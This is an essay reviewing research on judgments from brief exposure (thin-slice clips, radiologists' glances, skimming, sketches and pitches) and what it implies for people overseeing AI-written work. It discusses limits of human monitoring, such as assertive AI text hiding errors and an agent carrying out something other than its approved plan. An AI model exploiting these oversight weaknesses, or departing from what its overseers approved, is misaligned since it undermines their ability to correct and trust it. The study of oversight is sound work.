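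Researchers have also checked how well short recordings predict other things about a person. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, found that single minutes predicted less well than the full five-minute video, but the first two minutes together predicted nearly as well for five of the six behaviors. Wang, Chen and Hall (2020), in *Predictive Validity of Thin Slices of Verbal and Nonverbal Behaviors*, found much the same with 60 students. One minute predicted somewhat less than the whole conversation, and two or three minutes predicted about as much. They analyzed only pairs of behavior and outcome that had shown at least a weak relationship over the full five minutes. Some of those relationships will have been flukes of the full recording, so this choice probably makes single minutes look slightly worse than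 they are.

The evidence on where to take an excerpt is less consistent. In Carney and colleagues' experiment, the first minute was usually the least informative. Judges who saw five seconds from the first minute could barely tell who was extraverted (a correlation of 0.02), while those who saw five seconds from the third minute reached 0.42. When judges saw a full 60 seconds, the starting point made little difference. In the 2015 research on gaze and nodding, the opening segment was the least representative in three of four studies. But Wang and colleagues found no best position, and Murphy and Hall cite research on medical visits and technical support calls in which the first minute or two predicted satisfaction or other important outcomes.

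An overseer who wants to judge the general manner of a long piece of work could therefore reasonably read a few short passages from different places and stop. The opening is a doubtful choice as the only passage, at least in conversations, where people start out stiff and conventional. The introduction to a report may be unrepresentative for similar reasons, although none of these experiments tested documents. Stopping early makes sense only for qualities that show throughout the work. Short excerpts can mislead even in behavioral research. Murphy and Hall describe a study of deaf children playing with their mothers in which three-minute excerpts would have led the researchers to considerably different conclusions than the full 18 minutes did.

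### Ratings of teachers and what their students learn

The judges predicted how students would rate their college teachers, but this does not show that they could also predict how much the students learned. Ambady and Rosenthal wrote that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best criterion but was very difficult to obtain, and they cited research in which student ratings correlated with learning.

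That link makes student ratings a reasonable stand-in, but it doesn't show that the clips capture the part of the ratings that reflects learning. The judges and the students whose ratings served as the criterion were all undergraduates. If undergraduates tend to like energetic, confident teachers whether or not they learn from them, strangers who see energy and confidence in a silent clip will predict the ratings very well. Consistent with this, confidence and dominance were among the best predictors of students' ratings but among the worst predictors of the principal's ratings in the second study, though with 13 teachers in each study, some of that difference may be chance.

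In *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu (2011) measured teachers' effectiveness by gains in student achievement. In three experiments, judges watched videos of teachers whose record of raising test scores was known to the researchers, and tried to identify the effective ones. The judges agreed closely with one another but were poor at the task, and experienced judges also did poorly. This is the pattern to expect when people share an idea of good teaching that predicts results poorly.

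In *Who sees the most?* (Begrich, Fauth and Kunter, 2020), university students, middle school students and experts in educational research watched 30 seconds of classroom video and rated how well the teacher managed the class, how much the lesson made students think, and how supportive the teacher was. The researchers compared these ratings with data on the filmed students' learning over time. In all three groups, raters agreed with one another and their ratings had some power to predict learning. Begrich and colleagues also cite their own earlier study, which had a similar result, as initial evidence.

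The two sets of findings may be compatible because the raters were answering different questions. The judges who failed were trying to decide whether a teacher was effective, while Begrich and colleagues asked about particular features of the lesson. In Strong and colleagues' own data, some specific items about instruction from an established observation checklist predicted achievement, even though the judges' verdicts did not. If that explanation is right, overseers would do better to report what they can see in an excerpt, such as whether each claim has a source, and let someone with outcome data work out which of those features predict good work. However, the evidence for this is thin, and a statistically significant link between ratings and learning can still be too weak for decisions about an individual teacher.

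### When the person in the clip wants to mislead

Liars are trying to fool their audience, while teachers in a classroom usually are not. In the usual lie-detection experiment, people describe someone they like or dislike, sometimes truthfully and sometimes pretending the opposite, and judges watch a short clip and rate how honest they seem. The 16 lie-detection results in the 1992 meta-analysis had an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for other social ones, although the difference was not significant. Ambady and Rosenthal acknowledge a critic's point that when researchers count correct answers instead, accuracy rarely exceeds 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

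A much larger review, Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), found lower accuracy. It combined results from more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids or training and were right 54% of the time on average. They labeled 61% of true statements as true but only 47% of lies as lies. If we treat a lie as a fault, the hit rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 39%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. An overseer with a d′ of 1 would be much better at telling faulty work from sound work than these judges were at telling lies from truths. Part of the gap between this result and the correlation of 0.31 probably comes from averaging, since Bond and DePaulo counted individual verdicts and the earlier studies pooled ratings.

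The judges also called statements true more often than false, which works badly when the job is to find rare false statements.

Earlier reviews that Ambady and Rosenthal discuss found that judges detected lies better when they had access to the words. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly support the theory that liars give themselves away through channels they can't control well. On that theory, words are the easiest to control, followed by the face, the body and then tone of voice, so a reader of text has only the least revealing channel. Words can help because they contain claims that a listener can check for contradictions or against known facts. Checking claims takes a different kind of reading from forming an impression, and usually more time.

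### Fluent and assertive AI writing

Short clips work as well as they do partly because people behave consistently. Someone who is outgoing in the third minute of a conversation is usually outgoing in the fifth. AI-written text is often just as consistent in style, so a page or two will show its tone and clarity, but not a fault confined to another page.

The experiments with teachers also suggest why overseers may not notice this limit. In the silent clips, a confident manner strongly predicted students' approval of a teacher. People can easily treat confidence as a sign of competence, even in text from a language model, which can sound equally confident whether its claims are true or false.

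In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write in more and less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. People's overall quality scores also under-represented factual accuracy compared with other qualities. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training a model on human ratings makes its output more assertive, as one would expect if raters reward an assertive tone.

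*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is worse than the result for the conversation videos, where more material did no harm on average. Unlike a longer video, which shows more of the person's behavior, a longer explanation may add only persuasion.

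Both experiments used old models. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, so people who trust a fluent answer are wrong less often. But overseers must find the errors that remain, and better models write those as fluently as their correct answers.

People can judge an AI's answers more accurately when the text expresses doubt. In a 2024 experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues), 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

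Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging every sentence would not have the same effect, because readers couldn't tell the doubtful claims from the solid ones. Matching wording to confidence depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so it doesn't help overseers notice errors the model is sure about.

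## What experts can tell from a half-second glance

Unlike an excerpt, a glance shows the overseer the whole work, but with almost no time to read it. Much of the research on glances comes from radiology, where biopsies and later scans show whether a patient had cancer. Radiologists who see an X-ray for only half a second judge it better than chance but much worse than usual.

### Gist perception

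People can recognize the general meaning of a scene, called its gist, within about a tenth of a second. As Raat and colleagues note, someone who sees a picture that briefly may be quite sure it contained an animal without knowing which animal or where it was.

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) explains this with two pathways in the visual system. The selective pathway recognizes one or a few objects at a time, and the viewer has to attend to each. The nonselective pathway registers properties of the whole image at once, such as the average size of objects or slant of lines. Those properties are often enough to tell a city from a forest, but they don't identify or locate particular objects.

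In some scenes, a glance can still help a viewer decide where to look. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, compare a bookshelf with a kitchen. A glance at a shelf of textbooks tells you that it probably holds no romance novels, but not where to find a particular book. A glance at a kitchen also suggests where the toaster will be. In older theories of radiology, first impressions work as they do in the kitchen, guiding the eyes to suspicious spots. Evans and colleagues' results look more like the bookshelf, where a glance gives an overall impression but not a location.

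### Mammograms seen for half a second

In four experiments, Evans and colleagues showed experienced radiologists mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for half a second each. A white outline of the breast then replaced the image so they could not keep examining it. The radiologists rated how sure they were that the patient was healthy or needed further tests. When they had seen a whole breast, they also marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

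The radiologists' sensitivity, or d′, was close to 1. Raat and colleagues report 1.16 for images of a single breast, equivalent to an area under the curve of about 0.79, which means about a 79% chance of picking the abnormal image from a pair. But the radiologists' marks were no closer to the abnormality than chance would predict, even when they were confident that something was wrong.

The experiments also tested what the radiologists were responding to. They could still detect abnormality, though less well, when the left and right breasts came from different women, so they didn't need to compare the two sides. Their ratings were also almost unrelated to how dense the breast tissue looked. When they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, d′ fell to about 0.6 but stayed above chance. Small patches of tumor-free tissue, each about an eighth of a breast, gave a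 d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If a whole breast were eight such patches with independent signals, the combined d′ would be about 1, close to what the radiologists achieved with whole images.

They seem to have been picking up a faint change in texture across the tissue. The change is in the fine detail, whereas in ordinary scenes people usually pick up the coarse layout first. When the researchers blurred the images, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26, but when they removed the broad light and dark areas and kept the detail, it fell only to 0.96. An expert glancing at a shrunken image could therefore miss most of what they would see in the same glance at full size.

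Brennan and colleagues found traces of the same signal in mammograms taken before a cancer was visible. They showed 23 radiologists 200 images for half a second each. The median area under the curve was 0.81 for images with a current cancer. It was about 0.55 for earlier images of women who later developed cancer but had no visible sign of it yet, which is too close to chance (0.5) for decisions about individual patients. Still, the result suggests that radiologists can register a property of the whole image at a glance, even when there is no particular spot to find.

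For an overseer, this resembles a fault that shows throughout the work. A single wrong line in a program may not change how the lines around it look, so a glance would give an expert much less evidence.

### What longer viewing adds

Radiologists do much better when they can take their time. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for unhurried viewing of mammograms, compared with about 1 after a quarter of a second. For chest X-rays, the figures are 2.5 with free viewing and 1.0 after a fifth of a second.

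Their own experiment suggests that this gain comes from searching the image, and that a few more seconds to form a general impression add little. One group of 16 radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second. Another group of 11 could look for as long as they liked, but were told to rate their first impression and not to search for abnormalities. They took 5.5 seconds on average, compared with roughly two minutes for a routine screening examination. Their d′ was somewhat higher than the half-second group's, but their area under the curve was not significantly higher, and the researchers saw no clear benefit from the extra time. The groups were small, and one saw both breasts while the other saw one, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain.

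Raat and colleagues also tested 23 students without medical training. The students performed at chance overall, whether they had half a second or unlimited time. Radiologists evidently learn to see the signal. Those in this experiment had each read at least 2,000 scans in the previous year.

Radiologists may also pick up information at a glance that they miss in a careful examination. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had the same 19 radiologists judge 60 cases in half-second views and in normal viewing. The average area under the curve was 0.77 for the half-second views and 0.90 for normal viewing. Among the cancer cases, a radiologist's two ratings were essentially uncorrelated (0.01), so how suspicious a cancer looked at a glance didn't predict how suspicious it looked on examination. But single glances are noisy, which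 would lower this correlation even if both judgments were based on the same evidence.

However, multiplying each radiologist's two ratings together raised the area under the curve by about 3% on average, and lowered it for only two of the 19. The researchers also combined glance ratings averaged over 53 radiologists with the output of an AI system for detecting breast cancer. The area was 0.76 for the glances alone, 0.79 for the AI system alone and 0.88 for the combination. This second test used only 20 cancers, so its figures are uncertain. The results still give some reason to record a first impression before starting a detailed review, instead of letting the review replace it.

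### When nothing looks wrong

An overseer with too much to read might hope to glance at everything, examine whatever looks wrong and accept the rest. The best evidence on whether that would work comes from *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023). Thirty-nine readers, nearly all of them radiologists, saw 160 mammograms for half a second each and rated how likely each was to be abnormal, from 0 to 100. About seven weeks later, they rated the same images in a different order.

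The images came in four groups of 40. One group contained cancers and another was normal. The other two came from women who later developed cancer, with faint signs already visible in one group and none in the other. For telling cancers from normal images, the average area under the curve was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. Individual readers ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.87.

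The researchers then looked at the 20 images each reader rated most suspicious in each round and the 20 rated least suspicious. The table shows how many came from each group on average. For comparison, it includes the numbers expected from readers of this accuracy if suspicion followed bell curves of equal spread, as the formula for d′ assumes. Twenty images chosen at random would contain about five from each group.

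| | Among the 20 most suspicious | Expected | Among the 20 least suspicious | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 11 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Normal images | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Images from before a cancer diagnosis | 7 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

High ratings were informative, roughly as the formula predicts, but the 20 images rated least suspicious contained as many cancers as a random 20 would have. One possible reason is that a low rating can mean either that the tissue looked healthy or that the reader registered nothing useful in half a second.

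The readers put 11 of 40 cancers in their top 20 but only two of 40 normal images, so a cancer was 5.5 times as likely to end up there. If the same pattern held for an overseer checking work in which 2% of items are faulty, ranking among the most suspicious items would raise an item's probability of being faulty from 2% to about 10%, which is a good reason to open the full work. An item among the least suspicious would still have about a 2% chance of being faulty.

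The result may be less stark for easier material. This set had few obvious cancers, since each had been missed by one of the two radiologists who originally screened the case. If more of them had been obvious, fewer would probably have ended up among the least suspicious images. But an overseer's glance is least needed for obvious faults, since other checks are likely to catch them.

The readers were also inconsistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the median agreement between a reader's own two sets of ratings was 0.52, and agreement between different readers was 0.31. Only four of the 40 cancers ranked in the most suspicious quarter of the images in more than three-quarters of the sessions. A reader could therefore be about as accurate in both rounds while catching different cancers each time. Some readers were consistently better than others, and readers' accuracy in the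 two rounds correlated at 0.62. But the best third agreed with one another no more than the rest did.

Much of this inconsistency disappears when many people judge the same image. Gandomkar and colleagues averaged the 39 ratings of each image in each round, and agreement between the two sets of averages was 0.96. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how closely the averages of two panels will match, gives almost the same answer:

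39 × 0.31 / (1 + 38 × 0.31) ≈ 0.95

The observed figure might be slightly higher because the same people made up both panels, so any personal habits that lasted seven weeks would count as agreement.

Averages this repeatable can still be wrong. In the 2021 experiment, averaging the glances of 19 radiologists raised the area under the curve from 0.77 to 0.85, equivalent to raising d′ from about 1.0 to 1.5. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, averaging would have raised d′ above 4. The averaged glance was still less accurate than a typical radiologist working alone at normal speed.

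### Skimming a report

The radiologists had long practice with one type of image and could see all of it at once. An overseer cannot take in a 20-page report that way, and the nearest equivalent is to skim it.

Early experiments on skimming were discouraging. In 1982 Michael Masson had people read short texts at different speeds and then judge statements about them. Faster reading reduced accuracy about equally for important and unimportant information, so readers didn't seem to be focusing on what mattered most.

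Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, argued that short texts give readers little to skip. They used two magazine articles of about 3,000 words, on hypnosis and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and gave 32 students enough time to read only half of each. The students could skim all of one article but saw only the first or second half of the other, which they read at normal speed. Afterwards they judged whether statements about the articles were true.

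Skimming helped readers remember the important ideas, but not minor details or conclusions they had to infer from the text. In a second experiment, skimming had no advantage over reading either the first half or the second half of every paragraph. The skimmers spent more time on early pages, the tops of pages and the beginnings of paragraphs. Duggan and Payne think that people read a passage until it stops giving them enough new information, then jump to the next one. *Skim reading by satisficing* reports a later analysis of the eye movements, which found that readers did direct their attention to the most important information and remembered the text better as a result.

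An overseer who skims an AI system's report can therefore expect to learn its main claims, but will find it harder to tell whether they are right. Skimming gave no advantage for minor details or inferences. A wrong figure is often a minor detail, and readers have to infer that page 3 contradicts page 15. Because skimmers tend to read beginnings, they also give less scrutiny to errors late in a paragraph or report. This evidence is indirect, because the students were trying to remember accurate articles and none of these experiments asked people to find mistakes in what they skimmed.

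### A first look through code

Programmers often begin a review by looking quickly through the whole program. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers’ Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eyes of five graduate students as they reviewed six short programs, each with one deliberate error. On average, the students looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review, then concentrated on particular sections.

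Reviewers who spent less time on this first scan tended to take longer to find the error. The scan may have shown them how the program fitted together and which parts to suspect, much as a glance at a kitchen suggests where to find the toaster. The link is tentative because the study had five student reviewers, used programs of 12 to 23 lines, and didn't assign anyone to scan for longer.

The students also had up to five minutes for each program, so the experiment measured how a scan helps a full review, not whether a scan alone is enough to judge code. The errors suggest that it often wouldn't be. One program was supposed to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*, but it stopped one short because a condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". To notice this one-character error, a reviewer has to work out what the loop does on its last pass.

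### Viewing time and AI-generated images

The most direct evidence on how viewing time affects people's judgment of AI output comes from experiments with images. In most of them, people try to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Overseers usually know that an image is AI-generated, but many of the clues, such as a hand with six fingers, are also faults they would want to catch.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. More than 37,000 people took part in its main phase, which used 450 AI-generated images and 149 photographs. After their first five images, participants saw each image for a randomly chosen time. They correctly identified 72% of AI-generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose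 from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds but then leveled off.

These figures imply a d′ of about 1.2 after one second and 1.7 after twenty. Members of the public did about as well with these images after one second as radiologists did with mammograms after half a second. The members of the public had no special training, but they had been looking at people and photographs all their lives.

Longer viewing helped most with what the researchers call functional flaws, which are objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on these images improved by 18% between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11% for images with distorted bodies or an artificial-looking style. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and viewers have to know how the object works to spot them.

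For 43% of the AI-generated images, most viewers were wrong after one second, which is worse than guessing. After 20 seconds, that share fell to 17%. Accuracy on one image rose from 27% to 70%.

Extra viewing time helps only if there are visible signs that a face is fake. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance*, showed 38 people faces for between a sixtieth of a second and a full second. Even at the shortest exposure, viewers correctly identified more than 83% of the faces made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They correctly identified only about 20% of photographs in which software had swapped one person's face for another's, but improved with more time. They were right about only 7% or so of faces from StyleGAN, an older generator that specializes in realistic portraits, and longer viewing made them slightly worse.

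The generators in Kamali and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones leave fewer visible flaws. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on portraits from a later version of Midjourney than the one Kamali and colleagues used. They were right 54% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, as low as for people judging whether a stranger is lying. Pavão had picked the most realistic of several attempts at each image, so a random selection would have been easier. Quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate, but participants chose how long to look, so careful people may have been both slower and better at the task.

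Viewers in a hurry can also rely on the wrong cue. In experiments by De Winter (2025), people making quick choices tended to assume that futuristic designs were AI-generated. This habit can lead them to miss a conventional-looking fake or mistake an unusual but real design for AI work.

People may have some sense of which of their quick judgments to distrust. In *Discriminability varies across themes of visual scenes in a 2AFC task*, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people pairs of matching scenes, one real and one AI-generated, and asked them after each choice how confident they were. People were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) had 54 people classify faces, which they did in under two seconds each with 65% accuracy. These participants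 rated their confidence only once, at the end, and those who felt surest of their ability were no more accurate than the others. Both results could hold if people can tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong but not how good they are compared with other people. An overseer could then use doubts about particular images to choose which to examine for longer, but an organization would learn little by asking its overseers how good they are at spotting flaws.

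## Expert judgment of sketches, pitches and early concepts

Most of the work behind a sketch, pitch or plan doesn't exist yet, so even careful evaluators have to fill in the missing parts from experience, and they then judge the result they have imagined. For example, if a coding agent's plan for a shop's billing software includes the line "move refunds to the new provider", an experienced programmer may picture code that handles partial refunds and expired cards, because a good colleague would write it that way. The programmer may approve the plan with that code in mind, and the agent may then write something else.

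How well an idea is presented affects what evaluators imagine. Design and marketing researchers have tested this by changing the presentation while keeping the idea the same.

### Better drawings of the same idea

In *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012) had four people with different levels of drawing skill sketch each of four ideas for a toaster. Each of 360 reviewers saw one sketch of each idea and ranked the ideas by creativity. The quality of each idea's sketch varied between reviewers, so no idea always had the best drawing. An idea was 2.3 times more likely to rank as the most creative when its sketch was of the highest quality.

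Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a clear drawing can show how an idea works and a poor one can hide it. But the reviewers were supposed to rank the ideas, and many evidently gave credit for the drawing. *The sketch quality bias* (2019) reports a similar result from 400 people who rated product ideas with and without sketches. The quality of a sketch strongly influenced how valuable people thought the idea was.

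In *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, Macomber and Yang (2011) had one engineering student draw a cube, a chair and a cell phone in several styles. About 100 people ranked each set of four drawings from 1 (liked least) to 4 (liked most), giving 584 usable responses. The table shows the average ranks for the shaded drawings. If people had no preference, every average would be about 2.5.

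| Style of drawing | Cube | Chair | Phone | Time to draw the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough sketch | 1.54 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 1 minute |
| Sketch with construction lines | 2.62 | 1.90 | 2.39 | 6 minutes |
| Finished hand sketch | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 7 minutes |
| Computer model | 2.75 | 3.01 | 2.11 | 2 hours |

People liked the rough sketches least and the finished hand sketches most. More effort did not always help. The computer model of the phone took two hours to make and ranked barely above the one-minute sketch. People who disliked the computer models called them "boring" and "bland". People were asked only which image they liked, so the experiment shows that finish affects a drawing's appeal, but not that people thought the better-drawn phone was a better phone.

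Drawing skill may be a poor clue to design quality. Macomber and Yang cite an earlier study by Yang and Cham in which engineers' sketches varied widely in realism, but their realism was unrelated to the quality of the final designs.

### Longer descriptions of the same idea

Written ideas can similarly benefit from length. *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* (Kornish and Jones, 2021) examined nine sets of ideas, including cake frostings, insurance and health apps. Longer descriptions received higher creativity ratings, with an average correlation of 0.34.

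Creative ideas might take more words to explain, so Kornish and Jones also ran experiments. In one, they added repetition and obvious remarks to the descriptions of 29 ideas for student products. The description of a plastic storage box, for example, gained a sentence explaining that the box would be made of plastic and therefore durable. This padding raised the average creativity rating by 0.10 points. Adding minor new details instead, such as a handle, raised it by 0.17. In another experiment, cutting descriptions to about 30 characters lowered the average rating from 3.30 to 2.70.

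These effects depended on what people were asked. Padding did not change how likely they said they were to buy the product. In the experiment with very short descriptions, length did affect buying intentions, but less than half as much as it affected creativity ratings. An overseer may therefore be harder to sway when asked whether a plan would work for a particular shop than when asked whether it is good or creative.

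### Raw product ideas and later sales

To test whether early ratings identify better ideas, researchers need ideas that someone later carried out. *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) used ideas from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas submitted to its website. The study covered 160 products that had reached Quirky's store, according to *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017). Consumers who didn't know the products read the original ideas and said how likely they would be to buy them. Experts in marketing and product development read the same ideas and estimated how many units would sell.

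Ideas that scored one standard deviation higher later sold at a rate about 50% higher. Consumers' ratings predicted the market better than experts' ratings did. Bettencourt reports that the experts' ratings predicted sales with some success but did poorly on other outcomes, such as the number of units sold. While the study was still under way, Kornish said in an interview with Shari Morwood, an innovation consultant, that the experts had disagreed with one another and that their ratings had not been predictive.

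The comparison was lopsided, because only seven experts but about 100 consumers rated each idea. Suppose individual experts and consumers were equally accurate, and any two people's ratings correlated at 0.1. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating of 100 people would still correlate with sales about 45% more strongly than the average of seven. The tasks also differed, because experts had to predict what other people would do, while consumers only had to report what they themselves would do.

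Kornish and Ulrich also found that ratings of the raw ideas predicted consumers' interest in the final designs better than that interest predicted sales. An idea's appeal seems to last through development fairly well, but sales depend on many other things. Quirky had already chosen these products from thousands of submissions, so the study shows how well people can sort promising ideas but provides little evidence of how well they can spot hopeless ones.

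### Short summaries of new companies

*Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) studied a mentoring service for entrepreneurs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A staff member wrote a short summary of each new business idea in a standard form. The service sent each summary to an average of 144 mentors, most of them experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Without meeting the founders, the mentors said whether they wanted to work with the venture. The researchers later checked which of 652 ventures had achieved regular sales. Founders never learned how many mentors had been interested, so an idea's popularity could not help it succeed by encouraging them.

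Ventures that attracted more mentors were modestly more likely to succeed. About 22% of all ventures reached regular sales. When mentor interest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of success was 5.4 percentage points higher, or 3.8 points after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as industry and patents. The larger figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, compared with 0.39 in the meta-analysis of short behavioral excerpts. The correlation may be lower partly because nobody asked the mentors for a forecast. Some said they volunteered for whatever technology or application interested them.

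The link came from ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same difference between sectors. Experts could not tell good ventures from bad in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software.

Scott and colleagues suggest that this is because some companies stay closer to their original idea than others. A company founded on a patented medical device will probably end up selling something like that device. A web company can test its idea cheaply and change it, sometimes completely. Mentors may judge the idea in its first summary correctly, but the company may end up selling something else.

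Specialist knowledge didn't seem to help. In research-heavy industries, interest from mentors who had worked mainly in other industries predicted success, while interest from specialists did not. This doesn't show that an individual specialist was a worse judge, because each venture's averages covered about 110 outside mentors but only 30 specialists.

### Forecasts for new circus acts

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared how well circus creators and managers could forecast the success of new acts, in a field study with 339 circus professionals. Creators predicted the public's reactions significantly better than managers, as Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss* reports. Managers did no better than people with no circus background. The public watched the acts on video, so the acts already existed, and the forecasters had less to imagine than someone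 reading a pitch.

One proposed explanation is that creators regularly come up with many possible solutions, while managers mostly compare ideas with established standards. *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Berg's conclusion that as people learn more about their field, their forecasts of new ideas will probably get worse or at best stay the same. The article also describes experiments by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which uncertainty made people less able to recognize a creative idea, even though people generally say they value creativity.

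### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgment, and Klein for research on experts who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain signs that usually precede the same outcome, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Even strong confidence doesn't show that either condition holds.

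The table applies these conditions to the evidence so far. Its entries on cues and feedback are partly guesswork, because most of the studies did not measure them.

| Who judged what | Regular cues | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, mammograms at a glance | Yes, in the texture of the tissue | Some, from biopsies and later scans | Well above chance |
| Reviewers, toaster sketches | Drawing skill is a poor cue to merit | None | Better drawings raised the rankings |
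| Experts, household products | Weak, since sales depend on much besides the idea | Slow, and only for products that someone makes | Less accurate than a large consumer panel |
| Mentors, hardware and life sciences | Moderate, since the idea tends to last | Years later | Modest accuracy when pooled |
| Mentors, software and consumer ventures | Weak, since companies change their ideas | Years later | No detectable accuracy |
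| Circus creators | Probably, in how audiences react | Prompt, if they see audiences react | More accurate than managers |
| Circus managers | Probably the same | Probably less direct | No better than ordinary observers |

The conditions help explain the results for new companies. Mentors waited years for feedback in every industry, but their interest predicted success only where the original idea was likely to last. Faster feedback could explain the circus creators' advantage, but so could styles of thinking, which is Berg's explanation.

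Quirky's consumers met neither condition, but they could predict sales without expert intuition because they were a sample of potential buyers, and their own preferences were evidence about the market. An organization building software for its own staff could likewise ask twenty future users about a draft, in addition to an expert. Kornish and Ulrich found that panels of about that size gave reliable predictions. This works for questions about what people want. Future users of the billing system could say whether they would like its refund screen, but not whether the refunds would be correct.

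### Learning to judge AI drafts

An overseer who reads many drafts from one AI system may learn some useful cues. For example, a programmer might notice that when an agent's plan doesn't name the cases it will test, the finished code usually fails on unusual refunds. But companies replace their models often, and a cue that worked for one model may not work for the next. The overseer then has to learn new cues, but may not realize that the old ones have stopped working.

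Polish is an especially poor cue to the quality of an AI system's idea. In Macomber and Yang's experiment, a student spent two hours making the computer model of a phone, so a finished image at least showed that someone had put time into it. An image generator can now produce one in seconds, and a language model can write a long plan almost as fast. If one model prepared all the drafts in a batch, they will probably look equally polished, so polish won't affect their ranking much. It is more likely to mislead an overseer who compares an AI system's draft with a colleague's rough notes, or who has to decide whether a single draft is good enough to carry out.

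A standard format reduces this problem. Kornish and Jones recommend making all descriptions the same length or adjusting the ratings for length. At the mentoring service, one staff member wrote almost all the summaries in the same plain style. An organization can ask both people and AI systems to submit every plan on one page with the same headings.

Feedback is also often poor. If the agent's code fails a test ten minutes after the programmer approves the plan, the programmer can learn something about similar plans. But an error in how the code handles refunds may surface six months later and be fixed by someone who never saw the plan, so the programmer who approved it may learn nothing. Even quick feedback can be hard to interpret, because the agent may have carried out a good plan badly.

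Overseers also rarely learn what would have happened to the drafts they rejected. Suppose an overseer accepts 40 of 100 draft plans, and 30 of the 40 succeed. If 45 of the 60 rejected plans would also have succeeded, the success rate is 75% in both groups, and the overseer did no better than choosing at random. An overseer who sees only the results of the accepted plans may still take them as a sign of good judgment.

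AI systems make this easier to check than it was for Quirky, which would have had to manufacture and sell its rejected products. An organization can have an agent carry out a few randomly chosen rejected plans in a test environment, then show the overseer the results next to the original ratings. Over time, this would show whether the overseer judges plans well, and could improve that judgment. The method suits work that can be checked quickly against a clear criterion, such as whether software runs correctly. It is less useful for judging a research proposal whose value may take years to emerge.

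The results for new companies also suggest that some plans deserve closer study than others. A plan that specifies the layout of a database everything else will depend on is like the patented medical device, and the overseer can learn a lot by examining it. If the plan is to look around the code and then decide what to do, approving it means little, and the overseer would do better to wait for a later version.

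### Dropping the weakest drafts

Even inaccurate early ratings can save work if the overseer uses them only to drop the least promising drafts. Suppose an AI system produces 100 drafts, and an overseer's ratings correlate at 0.3 with how good the finished versions would be. If both follow bell curves, the top-rated draft is really the best one only about 5% of the time. If the overseer instead drops the 20 lowest-rated drafts, the best draft is lost about 5% of the time, compared with 20% if the overseer drops 20 at random. With a correlation of 0.13, as for the new companies, dropping the 20 lowest-rated drafts would lose the best one about 12% of the time.

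Such a cut is also unreliable at removing bad work. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the worst draft has only a 46% chance of being among the 20 dropped.

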